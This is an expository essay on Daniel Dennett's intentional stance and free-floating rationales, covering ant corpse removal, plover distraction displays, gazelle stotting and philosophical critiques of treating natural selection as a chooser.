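# Dennett's "Mother Nature" and free-floating rationales: reading natural selection from the intentional stance

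## The three stances and what natural selection does

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) called natural selection "Mother Nature" when he described it as choosing designs for reasons. He used the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason why a trait or behaviour is beneficial, which explains why the trait is there even though the animal never thought of that reason and there was no designer to do so. Both ideas appear in Dennett's *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), an article about how to describe animal behaviour without deciding in advance what goes on in the animal's head. Critics among philosophers of biology, including Elliott Sober, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Samir Okasha, accept the theory of natural selection but ask, in different ways, whether talk of reasons and choices adds anything to it and whether such talk misleads.

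Dennett built both ideas on an older one about how people predict what a complicated thing will do next. At first, that older idea had little to do with evolution.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a human opponent might predict a chess-playing computer's next move. In principle, the opponent could take the physical stance and treat the computer as a physical object. This means finding out the state of the hardware and using the laws of nature to trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. Nobody would attempt this for a whole game, because there are far too many variables. But people do take the physical stance when a machine breaks down, as when they explain that it doesn't respond because nobody plugged it in or because there is flood water inside.

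In the design stance, one ignores the hardware and assumes that the machine has a certain design and will behave accordingly. An opponent who knew the program could predict its reply by working through the instructions by hand. The parts considered can be as small as transistors and switches or as large as a component that generates strategies and another that tests their consequences. Either way, the prediction holds only as long as nothing breaks. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) uses the simpler case of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from a glance at the clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But one has to go back to physics to predict what the clock will do if it is pumped full of liquid helium.

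The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. A person playing against one could still take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move given the rules, the position and the aim of winning, and expecting the program to make it. "Intentional" is a technical term here that covers beliefs, desires and other states that are about something, not only doing things on purpose. The player now assumes that the machine is well designed as well as in working order. This adds a way of being wrong, because a computer in perfect repair may have a weakness in its program and play a move that no rational player would have chosen. The stances do not compete, since the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing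 the machine.

Dennett later set out the method in steps. An observer first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and finally predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. The observer can attribute beliefs without looking inside the thing, by crediting it with all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. The basic desires are familiar ones, such as survival, food and the absence of pain, and the observer adds desires for whatever the agent takes to be the best means of satisfying them. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and assumes less when predictions fail.

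To apply the recipe to a chess computer, we credit it with knowing the position, because it has a record of where every piece stands, and with wanting to keep its stronger pieces, because its purpose is to win. If taking a knight would lose it a rook a few moves later, we predict that it will leave the knight alone. Often the recipe will not single out one move, but it still narrows the options. Dennett reckoned that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering.

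An intentional system is anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well, whatever it is made of. In 1971 Dennett added that this definition does not say such systems really have beliefs, but ten years later he held that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Stich (2011), who thinks the notion relies too heavily on ideal rationality, explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* how little it implies about inner workings. He uses Dennett's example of a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes are modelled closely on Mary's, while Sally produces the same behaviour as Ruth using a quite different program. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs and desires.

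This raises the worry that anything will count. Dennett raised it himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it will stay put, and it does. The prediction is correct but worthless, because everyone already knew the lectern would not move and the beliefs could be chosen to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance gives predictions that no other practical method provides. Anyone who treats natural selection as an agent has to show that the stance does the same there, and much of the later dispute is about whether it does.

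### Natural selection, adaptation and function

We can reasonably assume that a chess computer is well designed, because a programmer has usually tried to make it good at chess. Animals have no programmer, so Dennett put natural selection in the programmer's place. He imagined travellers who land on a distant planet and find things that move about, multiply and decay, but are otherwise quite unlike anything on Earth. If the travellers have reason to think that natural selection has been at work, they can expect the creatures to respond to common events mostly in ways that help them survive and propagate. They can then work out what the creatures need and which information would be useful to them, and begin to ascribe desires and beliefs to them.

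Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring inherit some of the variation, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives an example with wolves. Some wolves have longer legs and narrowly catch prey that others would miss. Because they eat better, they leave more young, and the young inherit the genes for long legs, so the next generation contains more long-legged wolves. One round of selection changes little, but the process can account for complex organs and new species because it repeats, with new variants arising in a population that earlier rounds have altered.

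Mutations occur regardless of whether they would be useful, and a variant that would help in a hundred generations is not favoured now if it leaves its bearers with fewer offspring. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, agreed with the biologist Richard Lewontin that the dynamics of selection "does not include foresight". Selection can only filter the variants that turn up, and a suitable one will spread if it does. Dennett's example was a snail species attacked by a parasite that castrates its host. The snails may evolve a defence. If they don't, the parasite may wipe out both them and itself, or the two may go on indefinitely in some half-stable cycle. This is more guarded than his 1971 claim that evolution "must" do its job over the long run.

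An adaptation is a trait that selection spread or preserved because of what the trait does. Before Darwin, the best explanation for such traits was a benevolent creator, and William Paley gave this argument its most influential form in 1802. Natural selection explains the same traits without appealing to a mind. It also gives a way of saying what a trait is for, and the heart is the usual example.

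A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise. The two effects have always gone together, so any process that favoured animals with good hearts also favoured animals with noisy ones. But the ancestors of today's animals survived because their blood circulated, and the noise contributed nothing. Selection for a property happens when that property causes its bearers to survive or reproduce better, so philosophers say that there was selection for pumping and not for noise. *Function and Teleology* argues that pumping therefore explains why there are hearts today and that the noise does not.

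The effect that explains why a trait exists is the trait's selected-effect function. The idea comes from an analysis by the philosopher Larry Wright, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives in two clauses. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. This definition excludes accidental benefits. Noses hold up glasses and doctors learn from heartbeats, but neither fact explains why people have noses or hearts. The definition also allows a trait to perform its function badly, so a heart with a hole in its dividing wall still has the function of pumping. Robert Cummins proposed a rival account in 1975, on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the whole. On that account, a heart too damaged to keep blood circulating lacks the function. Cummins's notion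 suits physiologists studying how a body works, but free-floating rationales require the historical notion because Dennett offers them as explanations of why a trait exists.

### Ants that carry out their dead

Unlike hearts, behaviour can look intelligent, so it raises the question of what anybody had in mind. Many ants remove dead nestmates from the nest, and Wilson, Durlach and Roth (1958), in *Chemical Releasers of Necrophoric Behavior in Ants*, investigated what prompts them. When a worker of the harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex badius* finds a corpse that has been decomposing for a day or more, she touches it repeatedly with her antennae, picks it up and carries it towards the refuse pile. The researchers daubed a square of filter paper with an extract of dead ants and laid it near the nest entrance with five clean squares. In each of three trials, the first workers to meet the treated square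 took it to the refuse within five minutes, while the clean squares stayed more or less where they were for hours.

Workers also took seeds, which they would normally ignore or store, to the refuse pile once the seeds carried the extract. They did the same with healthy live ants daubed with it. These ants got up and walked home, and this went on for an hour or two at a time. The researchers also soaked corpses in acetone for one to three weeks to remove the chemicals. Workers licked and chewed these bodies and carried one of them into the nest. When the researchers put the extract back on a washed corpse, the same workers took it straight to the refuse pile. Of the pure compounds tested, only oleic acid, a fatty acid, produced the response.

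So the ants react to a chemical and not to death, but removing corpses does seem to protect them from disease. In *Keep the nest clean*, Diez, Lejeune and Detrain (2014) placed ten corpses in each of thirty laboratory nests of the common red ant. Half the nests had a wide exit, and the other half had exits with holes two millimetres across, through which an ant could leave but could hardly drag a body. After 50 days, 94.0 per cent of the workers with a wide exit were alive, compared with 87.4 per cent of the others, and the difference was already significant on the eighth day. In a preliminary trial, the type of exit by itself made no difference to survival.

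The experiment shows a present benefit, but a selected-effect function is a claim about the past. The nests also had no queens, so the survival figures don't directly measure reproduction. Still, hygiene is the obvious candidate for why the behaviour evolved. Selection may still have variation to act on. Willeput and Detrain (2026), in *Prophylaxis in ant societies*, found that colonies of the yellow meadow ant differ in how they deal with corpses, though some of that difference may come from the workers' ages and tasks rather than from inheritance. The ants in their test removed corpses even though the corpses carried no infection.

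There is a good reason for the ants' behaviour, but the ants can't know it. An ant that will carry a healthy, living sister to the refuse pile has no idea of hygiene. Chappell (2005), in *Nature's Mind*, discusses the ants and concludes that the goal belongs to nature and not to the ant. Dennett's own example was a bird that feigns a broken wing to draw a predator away from its nest. He asked who had recognised the point of the trick, if the bird had not, and answered Mother Nature, "That is to say: nobody." Benzon (2015) quotes his reply at length in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*.

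### Two claims

That reply combines two claims that are easier to assess separately. One is that organisms have many features for reasons that nobody represented, and that these reasons explain why the organisms are as they are. For example, keeping disease out of the nest was a reason for removing corpses long before any biologist wrote it down. Benzon accepts nearly everything Dennett says about the bird but objects to this claim. In Benzon's view, the rationale is a concept in the observer's mind that corresponds to a pattern in the world, and Dennett wrongly treats it as a thing.

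The other claim is that one may take the intentional stance towards natural selection itself, treating it as a chooser that picks designs for those reasons. Dennett did not mean that selection has a mind, and he put words such as "chose" in quotation marks. But he meant it as more than a figure of speech. In 1993 he wrote that explaining evolution by adaptation and explaining people by their beliefs and desires are the same sort of explanation, with the same principles.

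A person can accept the claim about reasons and reject the claim about selection. They would agree that ants carry out their dead because it keeps the nest healthy, but would explain this historically, without a chooser, by saying that colonies with the habit lost fewer workers and left more descendants. In *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, von Bülow (2014) uses Dennett's own recipe against the claim about selection. The recipe calls for beliefs as well as desires, but von Bülow argues that Mother Nature's beliefs explain nothing, because she simply does what she "desires" to do. Dennett would have resisted separating the two claims. He denied that biologists can establish what a trait was selected for without some appeal to what Mother Nature "had in mind". If he was right, anyone who rejects the chooser will have trouble defending the claim about reasons.

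## Dennett on reasons that nobody represents

Dennett's argument for free-floating rationales grew out of a practical problem in ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. In the early 1980s, ethologists wanted to escape the behaviourists' ban on mental terms, and *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* offered them the intentional stance as an interim language. Descriptions in this language often turn out to credit an animal with more understanding than it has. Dennett asked what researchers should then do with the reason they had attributed to the animal.

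### From the bird to its ancestors

Dennett developed his answer using the example of a bird that feigns a broken wing. Once the predator has followed it far enough from the nest, the bird flies off. Ornithologists have recorded this display in 285 species from 52 families, which suggests that it evolved several times independently.

Dennett spelled out what a bird would have to think to fake a broken wing on purpose. He wrote the bird a soliloquy, a device he borrowed from the biologist Richard Dawkins. The bird would have to reason that its chicks are defenceless and that the predator will soon find them unless something distracts it. It would also have to see that the predator would like to eat an adult bird but will only chase one it thinks it has a chance of catching, and that a bird with a broken wing would seem to offer that chance. This requires understanding another animal's desires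 and beliefs, and how evidence changes them. Dennett thought it extremely unlikely that any bird understood these things. In his more realistic soliloquy, the bird sees a predator and feels a sudden urge to do its silly dance.

Suppose the display is just a reflex. Dennett held that we should then stop crediting the bird with the reasoning, but that the reasoning still helps explain the display. The display looks like an injury and happens when a predator threatens the young because, among the bird's ancestors, it fooled predators. In a passage that Benzon quotes in *In Search of Dennett’s Free-Floating Rationales*, Dennett therefore wrote that "we pass the rationale from the individual to the evolving genotype".

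For Dennett, clever-looking behaviour has a free-floating rationale only if it is no coincidence. A branch that falls and frightens off a fox also protects the nest, but its fall has no rationale, because protecting nests doesn't explain why it fell. This makes a free-floating rationale closely related to a selected-effect function. The function of the display is to draw predators away, and the rationale adds why the display would work, including premises about what predators want and can see.

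Those premises make a rationale testable. Dennett's example was the eye spots on the wings of some moths and butterflies. Nobody imagines that a moth thought of them, but if they are there to deceive predators that hunt by sight, we shouldn't expect them on moths whose only predators are bats. For Dennett, saying that a rationale is there means only that it predicts things of this kind within some domain.

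Benzon accepts the example and would be content to give "deceive" a technical sense that requires no intention. He argues that birds can deceive without knowing it, just as rocks can be hard without knowing it. He sees no need to ask who appreciated the trick. He also complains that biologists know how to translate talk of "selfish" genes into ordinary causal terms, while Dennett never offered a translation for rationales. One isn't hard to supply: ancestors that performed the display near a threatened nest drew predators off and so left more young. But if that is all a rationale is, why did Dennett insist on calling it a reason? Dennett took up that question directly thirty years later.

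### How a world of causes comes to contain reasons

Dennett's essay *The Evolution of Reasons* (2013) separates two meanings of the English word "why". "How come?" asks what process led to something, and "what for?" asks what purpose it serves. A bend in a river has only a "how come" explanation, involving water and soil, while a bend in a canal may also have a "what for" explanation, such as the engineers' wish to avoid a hill. Dennett argues that evolution starts with processes that have only a "how come" explanation and eventually produces things that also have a "what for" explanation.

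The essay appeared in a collection on naturalism, the view that the natural sciences leave nothing out. Sachs, reviewing the collection in *Contemporary Philosophical Naturalism and Its Implications*, says that it examines whether Darwin eliminated purpose or explained it. Dennett held that Darwin explained it, so he disagreed with biologists and philosophers who think Darwinism leaves no purposes in nature. Rouse, in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, points out that Dennett also disagreed with people who accept that science finds no purposes and therefore give purpose a domain of its own, whether in human reason or in the mind of a divine designer.

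Dennett's account begins on a lifeless planet that has causes but no reasons. Some processes there already run in cycles, such as the tides, the seasons and thousands of chemical reactions that end where they began. A chance collision with an unrelated process can break a chemical cycle, but the cycle will last longer if a membrane happens to surround it and keep such disturbances out. Nothing has a purpose yet, because a sheltered cycle outlasts an exposed one only in the way that a stone lasts longer in a cave than on a beach.

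Gradually, some of these things begin to make more of their own kind. Those that persist and reproduce better than the alternatives in their surroundings become more common. We can now ask why their parts are arranged as they are, and the answer is that things with this arrangement kept going when others did not. Dennett counted this as a "what for" answer because it cites what the arrangement is good for, even though every step towards the arrangement was an ordinary cause.

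Dennett knew that the term "free-floating rationale" made some readers suspect him of believing in ghosts. He replied that these reasons are no more mysterious than numbers or centres of gravity. The planets had a number before anyone could count, and asteroids had centres of gravity before there were physicists. An asteroid's centre of gravity is a point that we calculate from how its mass is distributed, not a part that we could dig out, and we can get it wrong. Similarly, the rationale of the broken-wing display is not inside the bird, but we would be wrong about it if the display had never fooled predators.

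Benzon finds it unclear what corresponds to the asteroid in this comparison. He suggests the pattern of interaction between the parent, the chicks, the predator and their surroundings. This seems to help Dennett, since the pattern existed before anybody observed it.

The essay also describes natural selection as an "automatic reason finder" that has "competence without comprehension". Dennett meant that selection improves designs without having a mind or understanding anything. "Competence without comprehension" became a slogan of his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), where it covers organisms as well. The Economist's review of the book, *How humans became intelligent*, illustrates the idea with computers, which can perform complex calculations without understanding arithmetic. An animal can likewise behave in a finely tuned way without understanding why.

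Dennett advised researchers to start by assuming that animal minds, including those of chimpanzees, are profoundly different from ours. He agreed with the primatologist Frans de Waal that if chimpanzees behave as we do, the simplest assumption is that similar psychological processes lie behind the behaviour, and he found that assumption attractive. But competence without comprehension is so common among living things that clever behaviour alone is weak evidence of understanding. A biologist who has found the rationale of a behaviour therefore still has to find out how much of it, if any, the animal understands.

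### Plovers and people on a beach

At a workshop on communication, Dennett remarked that birds which feign injury are merely performing innate responses, without purpose or deception. Carolyn Ristau, a researcher in animal behaviour, heard him and decided to find out whether he was right. Many biologists at the time thought the display was a fixed sequence of movements that plays out once triggered. Others thought it was a kind of convulsion caused by conflicting urges to flee and to attack. On these views, the bird should thrash about in no particular direction.

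Ristau borrowed Dennett's way of grading descriptions of an animal. A zero-order description treats the display as a reflex and mentions no mental states. In a first-order description, the bird wants to lead the intruder away. In a second-order description, the bird thinks about what the intruder thinks. Ristau set out to test the first-order description. She predicted that, if it were correct, the displays would lead away from the young, the bird would watch the intruder, and it would change its behavior if the intruder didn't follow.

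Ristau studied piping plovers, small sand-coloured shorebirds, on an island off the coast of Virginia. A person walked near the eggs or chicks, sometimes following a displaying bird, while an observer filmed. She would have preferred a more natural predator, but her remote-controlled stuffed raccoon had technical problems on the beach.

In 44 of 45 cases, following the bird to where it last displayed would have taken the intruder further from the young. The birds often moved to a new position before starting a display. In all 13 cases in which they flew there, they flew closer to the intruder, and in 11 of these they also moved closer to the centre of the person's field of view. When the intruder did not follow, the bird stopped and approached again in 17 of 31 cases, and continued or intensified the display in another nine. In the five cases in which the intruder followed, the bird never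 approached again. Ristau found it harder to show that the birds were watching, because a plover's eyes are on the sides of its head, but her photographs show displaying birds looking back over their shoulders.

These results rule out random thrashing, and a bird trying to escape would hardly fly towards the intruder. The rationale also predicts these results, and an observation of the killdeer, a close relative of the piping plover, fits it especially well. A killdeer rarely feigns injury in front of a cow, which has no interest in eating birds but may step on the eggs. Instead, it may fly at the cow's face, making the cow swerve.

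The experiments provide less evidence about whether the display evolved for this reason. Ristau's intruders followed the birds because that was their job, so the results don't show how often a fox falls for the trick or whether parents that display raise more young. Comparisons between species are more relevant. The display is more common among birds whose range extends to high latitudes, where summer days are long and predators that hunt in daylight have more time to find nests. A trick that depends on being seen should be more useful there. This is the same kind of evidence as the absence of eye spots where bats are the only predators.

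Ristau concluded that the plover wants to lead the intruder away and that it probably has conscious control over its behaviour. The second conclusion goes well beyond the counts, because a simple rule, such as "if the intruder isn't coming after you, go back and start again", would produce much the same behaviour. The first conclusion needs less support on Dennett's view, which is that a creature wants something if we can reliably predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. Ristau's plovers meet that standard fairly well, so Dennett's remark at the workshop looks too dismissive.

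But the plovers don't seem to understand how the trick works. When the intruder fails to follow, the bird walks normally or flies back towards the person, which a bird with a broken wing couldn't do. Ristau found this perplexing, because a bird that knew its success depended on the intruder believing in the injury would take more care to hide its good wing. So the plover may aim to get the intruder to leave, while the reason that feigning a broken wing achieves this is still free-floating. Dennett argued in 1983 that the whole rationale belongs to the bird's ancestry rather than to the bird, but the plovers' behaviour suggests that an animal can hold part of it.

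Ristau's other experiments tested which people the plovers treat as a threat. In one, two differently dressed people walked past a nest at a distance of 12 to 32 metres. One of them then walked up to the nest and stood over it, usually about twice. When both people later walked past at a distance again, the birds reacted more strongly to the one who had approached (p < 0.001). In another experiment, plovers stayed off the nest for longer when a passer-by looked towards the dunes where the nest was than when the person looked out to sea. It makes sense for a parent to be wary of someone who has found the nest or is looking towards it. But in the first experiment the birds may have learned to fear whoever came close, and in the second they could have responded to the direction of the person's body instead of the gaze.

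### Gazelles that leap in front of wild dogs

A gazelle that has seen a predator will sometimes leap high with stiff legs, which biologists call stotting. This takes energy and time that the gazelle could use to run away, so it looks like a mistake. One proposed rationale is that stotting shows the predator how fit the gazelle is. A gazelle in poor condition couldn't leap like that for long, so the signal is hard to fake. The predator would do better to chase another animal, and both would avoid a pointless run.

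FitzGibbon and Fanshawe tested this in a 1988 field study of Thomson's gazelles, recording which gazelles stotted at different predators, how often and for how long. If stotting advertises the ability to outrun a pursuer, gazelles should stot mainly at predators that run their prey down, such as wild dogs. Cheetahs stalk their prey and rely on a short sprint, so stamina matters less to them. As predicted, the gazelles were far more likely to stot at predators that run their prey down.

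In hunts by wild dogs, the gazelles that the dogs picked out had stotted at lower rates than those they ignored. Among the gazelles they chased, those that escaped were more likely to stot than those that died, and they stotted for longer. Gazelles also stotted less in the dry season, when they were probably in worse condition. This seasonal difference helps to distinguish the proposed rationale from the idea that stotting warns other gazelles, because a weak gazelle would have as much reason as a strong one to warn its relatives.

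Nobody manipulated the stotting, however, which limits what the study can show. A healthy gazelle both leaps more and runs faster, so survivors' having stotted more doesn't mean that stotting saved them. The dogs' choice of target is better evidence, since the proposed benefit is avoiding a chase altogether. But the dogs may have judged by some other sign of weakness, such as how an animal ran. FitzGibbon and Fanshawe concluded only that stotting "could be an honest signal" which the dogs take into account.

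The study does not establish what either animal understands. The rationale can be phrased as a message to the dog that this gazelle is too fast to be worth chasing, but the signal would work just as well if neither animal knew what it was for. The gazelle need only leap when it has energy to spare, and the dog need only prefer gazelles that leap less.

### Gould and Lewontin's objection

Both cases concern behaviour that biologists can watch and compare. Many claims about what traits are for have much less evidence behind them, and *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, attacked the habit of making such claims. Gould and Lewontin accused evolutionary biologists of reasoning like Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who believes that everything exists for the best and that noses were made to hold up spectacles. In their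 account, a biologist divides an organism into traits and thinks up a benefit for each. If a proposed benefit turns out to be wrong, the biologist thinks of another, and hardly ever considers that the trait may have no benefit that explains it.

Their title refers to the cathedral of St Mark's in Venice, whose domes rest on rounded arches. Where two arches meet, they leave a tapering triangular space, which the builders covered with mosaics. Any dome set on arches will leave such spaces, though the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might suppose the spaces were made for them. Gould and Lewontin thought that many features of organisms have a similar origin. The tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*, for example, may have shrunk as a side effect of changes in growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. The animal may have found some use for them, but that wouldn't explain why they were tiny.

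If Gould and Lewontin were right about biology in general, free-floating rationales would be hard to defend, because it is easy to invent a reason for almost anything. Dennett replied in the 1983 article, which is subtitled as a defence of the "Panglossian paradigm". He compared their arguments to those of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who objected to explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires, on the grounds that one can always find some belief that fits whatever a person has just done, so such explanations are too easy to be worth much. Dennett thought that both objections identify real dangers for careless users of the method, but that neither is a fundamental objection to the method itself. He also thought that the rival methods have dangers of their own.

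Dawkins seems to have thought that even this conceded too much, since he titled his commentary on the article "Adaptationism was always predictive and needed no defense". Others were not satisfied, and the journal was still printing responses seven years later, including Amundson's *Doctor Dennett and Doctor Pangloss* (1990).

Dennett's reply works well for stotting, because the proposed rationale led to predictions about predators, seasons and the dogs' choice of prey, any of which could have failed. The reply works less well for the front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*, because biologists can't watch the animal's behaviour and have few similar animals to compare it with. For a trait like that, they may never be able to tell a real rationale from an invented one.

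Part of the objection also survives for traits that biologists can study. If fit gazelles had turned out to stot no more than weak ones, most biologists would have looked for a different reason for stotting, and few would have decided that it has none. So a test can rule out a particular rationale without testing the general expectation that there is one. Likewise, if we learn that someone didn't go to the kitchen for a drink, we assume that they went for something else. We are usually right about people, but Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists hadn't justified the same confidence about organisms.

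### Rouse on whose reasons they are

A biologist could meet Gould and Lewontin's demand for evidence in every case and still doubt that the animals have reasons. Rouse, a philosopher at Wesleyan University, takes this position in response to Dennett's later essay. He accepts that there is purpose in nature, since living things keep themselves and their lineages going and can fail at it without an observer having to set the standard for failure. But he denies that anything other than a human being has distinct reasons for what it does.

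Rouse begins with Dennett's membranes, which keep disturbances out but must also let food in and waste out for the organism to survive. A corpse keeps its membranes for a while but is no longer an organism. Rouse concludes that the whole life cycle is what succeeds or fails, including the parts of its surroundings it depends on. Organisms also change those surroundings, so a lineage can survive by adapting to its environment or by altering it. The goal of continuing doesn't favour either way of surviving, so Rouse argues that it can't supply separate reasons for each part of what an organism does. He adds that it is often unclear what exactly an animal is responding to.

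Rouse then argues that Dennett conflated three senses of "reason". Reasons why something happens, such as why molecules form a bond, only explain it. Reasons for doing something also justify it, as avoiding capture justifies moving a threatened chess piece. Reasons to do something are whatever makes the outcome matter, such as the player's wish to win and the place of winning in the player's life. Dennett's "how come" and "what for" cover only the first two. People have many reasons to act because they take part in many activities and have to reconcile them, which they use language to do. Every other organism has only one reason to act, which is to carry on in whatever form it can.

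Rouse considers that Dennett might reply that people who have learned to give reasons can recognise the same patterns in creatures that cannot. Dennett had pointed out that a view can be lovely by human standards even if nobody sees it, whereas a person is a suspect only if somebody suspects them. Free-floating rationales could be like the lovely view, in that we need human practices to understand what a reason is, but the reasons would have been there without us. Rouse grants that successful evolutionary models pick out real patterns. But each model isolates a trait, assumes a range of possible variants and holds much else constant, and he doubts that many such models together describe the life of an actual animal.

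His most telling example is sickle-cell anaemia. One copy of the gene responsible gives a person some protection against malaria, while two copies cause the anaemia. Where malaria is present, there seems to be a reason for the gene to remain at a certain frequency in the population, but there is no reason for any particular child to have two copies. Dennett could accept this with little change to his view, because in 1983 he had already moved the rationale from the individual bird to the genotype. He would, however, have to be more careful about saying that organisms have reasons. The protection against malaria explains why the gene persists, and therefore why some children inherit two copies and have the anaemia, even though those children don't get the benefit.

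## Dennett on treating natural selection as a chooser

Dennett held that organisms have features for reasons nobody thought of. He also made the stronger claim that the intentional stance, which explains people by their beliefs and desires, explains natural selection by the same principles. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) compared the work of biologists with that of archaeologists and literary critics. Three years later, he defended the stronger claim in a reply to the philosophers Jon Ringen and Jonathan Bennett. He was still defending parts of his position in 2011, in reviews of a book by Godfrey-Smith (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011).

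### Gears, eggs and hidden engineers

Archaeologists who dig up an unfamiliar object can't ask its maker what it was for. The Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from ancient Greece, was found in a shipwreck in 1900. It was almost certainly a model of the planets' movements, rather than a clock or the works of a moving statue, because the gears would have made it an accurate model by the standards of Greek astronomy. Likewise, if a gadget would be bad at stoning cherries, that is evidence that it isn't a cherry stoner. Dennett thinks all interpretation works this way, by asking what a thing would be good at in order to find out what it is for.

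Makers are not the final authority on what their creations are for, even when we can ask them. Dennett pointed out that the computing machine is a very good word processor, even though Turing and von Neumann might disown that use of it. People are not always authorities on themselves either. Dennett once umpired a baseball game and, on a close call, signalled "out" with his thumb while shouting "safe". When the players asked which he had meant, he couldn't say. He decided that the shout should count because he had more practice at speaking than at signalling, but anyone else could have reached the same verdict by the same reasoning.

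When someone's own account fails like this, Dennett advised consulting the designer, as we might consult the designers of a robot that behaves oddly. He regarded people as artefacts designed by natural selection, which he called Mother Nature. We consult Mother Nature by taking the intentional stance towards selection and looking for the reasons behind its designs.

Dennett's example was a species of bird that lays four eggs. The biologist starts by supposing that four is somehow better than three or five. When we wonder why John turned down a party invitation, we likewise start by supposing that he had a reason that seemed good to him. The biologist then asks what would have to be true for four to be better, and estimates how much energy it takes to lay an egg, how much food there is and how many chicks survive. If the resulting explanation leads to a false prediction, the biologist looks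 for something it left out. Dennett thought that biologists learn more from such failures than from an explanation that fits everything they already know.

Dennett granted that we could describe natural selection without any of this language. But he thought the description would be cumbersome and full of unwanted detail, and would miss the pattern that makes prediction possible. He was willing to say that selection "recognizes" the value of a good design when one arises by chance, meaning that organisms with the design leave more copies of it. He added that selection looks cleverer than it is because the stupid designs have died out and we see only the successes.

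Dennett also imagined a world in which far-sighted bioengineers had secretly been helping evolution along. Biologists in that world might be unable to tell the engineers' organisms from the rest unless the engineers had labeled them. NovaGene, a real biotechnology company in Houston, labeled its products by spelling out its name in their spare DNA. But the biologists could work out what a feature was good for in the same way whether or not an engineer had been involved.

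The thought experiment supports the idea of free-floating rationales, because it separates the reason for a design from whether anyone had that reason in mind. It gives much weaker support to the claim that selection resembles an engineer, since two quite different processes can produce the same result. Dennett argued for that resemblance in 1993.

### Dull engineers

Ringen thought biologists could establish what a trait was selected for without intentional language, and Bennett thought we could establish what an animal has in mind without knowing anything about its evolution. Dennett observed that if both were right, biology would not need the intentional stance and psychology would not need evolution. He thought both were wrong, and he began his argument with how imperfect all agents are.

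Natural selection can only filter what turns up, so if it responded appropriately to every new situation, that would be by luck and not on principle. Dennett replied that no system, "human or otherwise", does so on principle. Such a system is an ideal, like a frictionless bearing, which real bearings only approximate.

Unlike natural selection, an engineer can think ahead. Dennett answered that some engineers are dull and set in their ways. Like selection, they will use a good solution if one turns up, but it may never occur to them, even if everyone can see afterwards that it was the right one. Other engineers are much cleverer, and a few are brilliant. When Dennett asked how flexible and sensitive to reasons something must be to count as a real agent, he saw only differences of degree.

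Dennett concluded that no line separates real agents from things that merely behave as if they were agents. We may therefore take the intentional stance wherever it reveals a useful pattern, including in evolution. He thought that biology and psychology seem to explain things differently mainly because evolution is so much slower than thought, and because people forget how heavily both disciplines rely on idealised assumptions.

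The lack of a sharp line is not enough to support this argument's conclusion that selection belongs on the scale. No exact height separates hills from mountains, but a puddle is neither. Bennett (1993) makes the same point in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, where he agrees that agency is a matter of degree but says that some things can "fall right off the bottom end of the scale".

Selection also differs from even a dull engineer in a way that doesn't look like a matter of degree. An engineer can accept a worse version for a while because it is a step towards a better one, and selection can't. Dennett had discussed this in 1990, when he asked whether a design that evolution could reach only through a worse intermediate stage would be evidence of a far-sighted designer. He noted that it would not be proof, because a lucky leap could also produce such a design. Still, even a dull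 engineer has a little foresight, and selection seems to have none. Dennett could answer that foresight is only one of the abilities that help an agent respond to reasons, and that selection may have enough of the others.

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (2021) agrees with Dennett that biologists would miss most of the important patterns in living things if they stopped talking about functions and purposes. But she holds that nothing in the process of selection resembles belief or reasoning. We could say of any eye that nature wanted the creature to see and believed that certain principles of optics would make this possible. We could say the same sort of thing about every other organ, and Millikan thinks such statements would be merely formulaic.

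### When a pattern is real

Dennett judged whether a stance was worth taking by whether it revealed a pattern, so he needed to say when a pattern is really there. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) began with a picture of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which gives five black bars. He then added random errors.

One way to send someone an exact copy is to list all 900 dots as black or white, which takes 900 bits. A shorter way is to give the rule "ten black, ten white" and then list the exceptions. As the number of exceptions grows, this method saves less, until it saves nothing. Dennett held that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

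We can often ignore the exceptions. Someone who bets that the next dot will fit the bars will sometimes lose but make money overall. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are real in this way. If we think about what a person sees and wants, we can easily predict that they will duck when someone throws a brick at them. We would have no hope of predicting this by following the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from there to the muscles.

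His main illustration was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It uses a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two on stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. These rules are the grid's entire physics. Some groups of cells travel across the grid, others consume them, and in principle one can build a working computer out of such groups. By one estimate, a machine that contains such a computer and can also copy itself would take about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were one millimetre wide.

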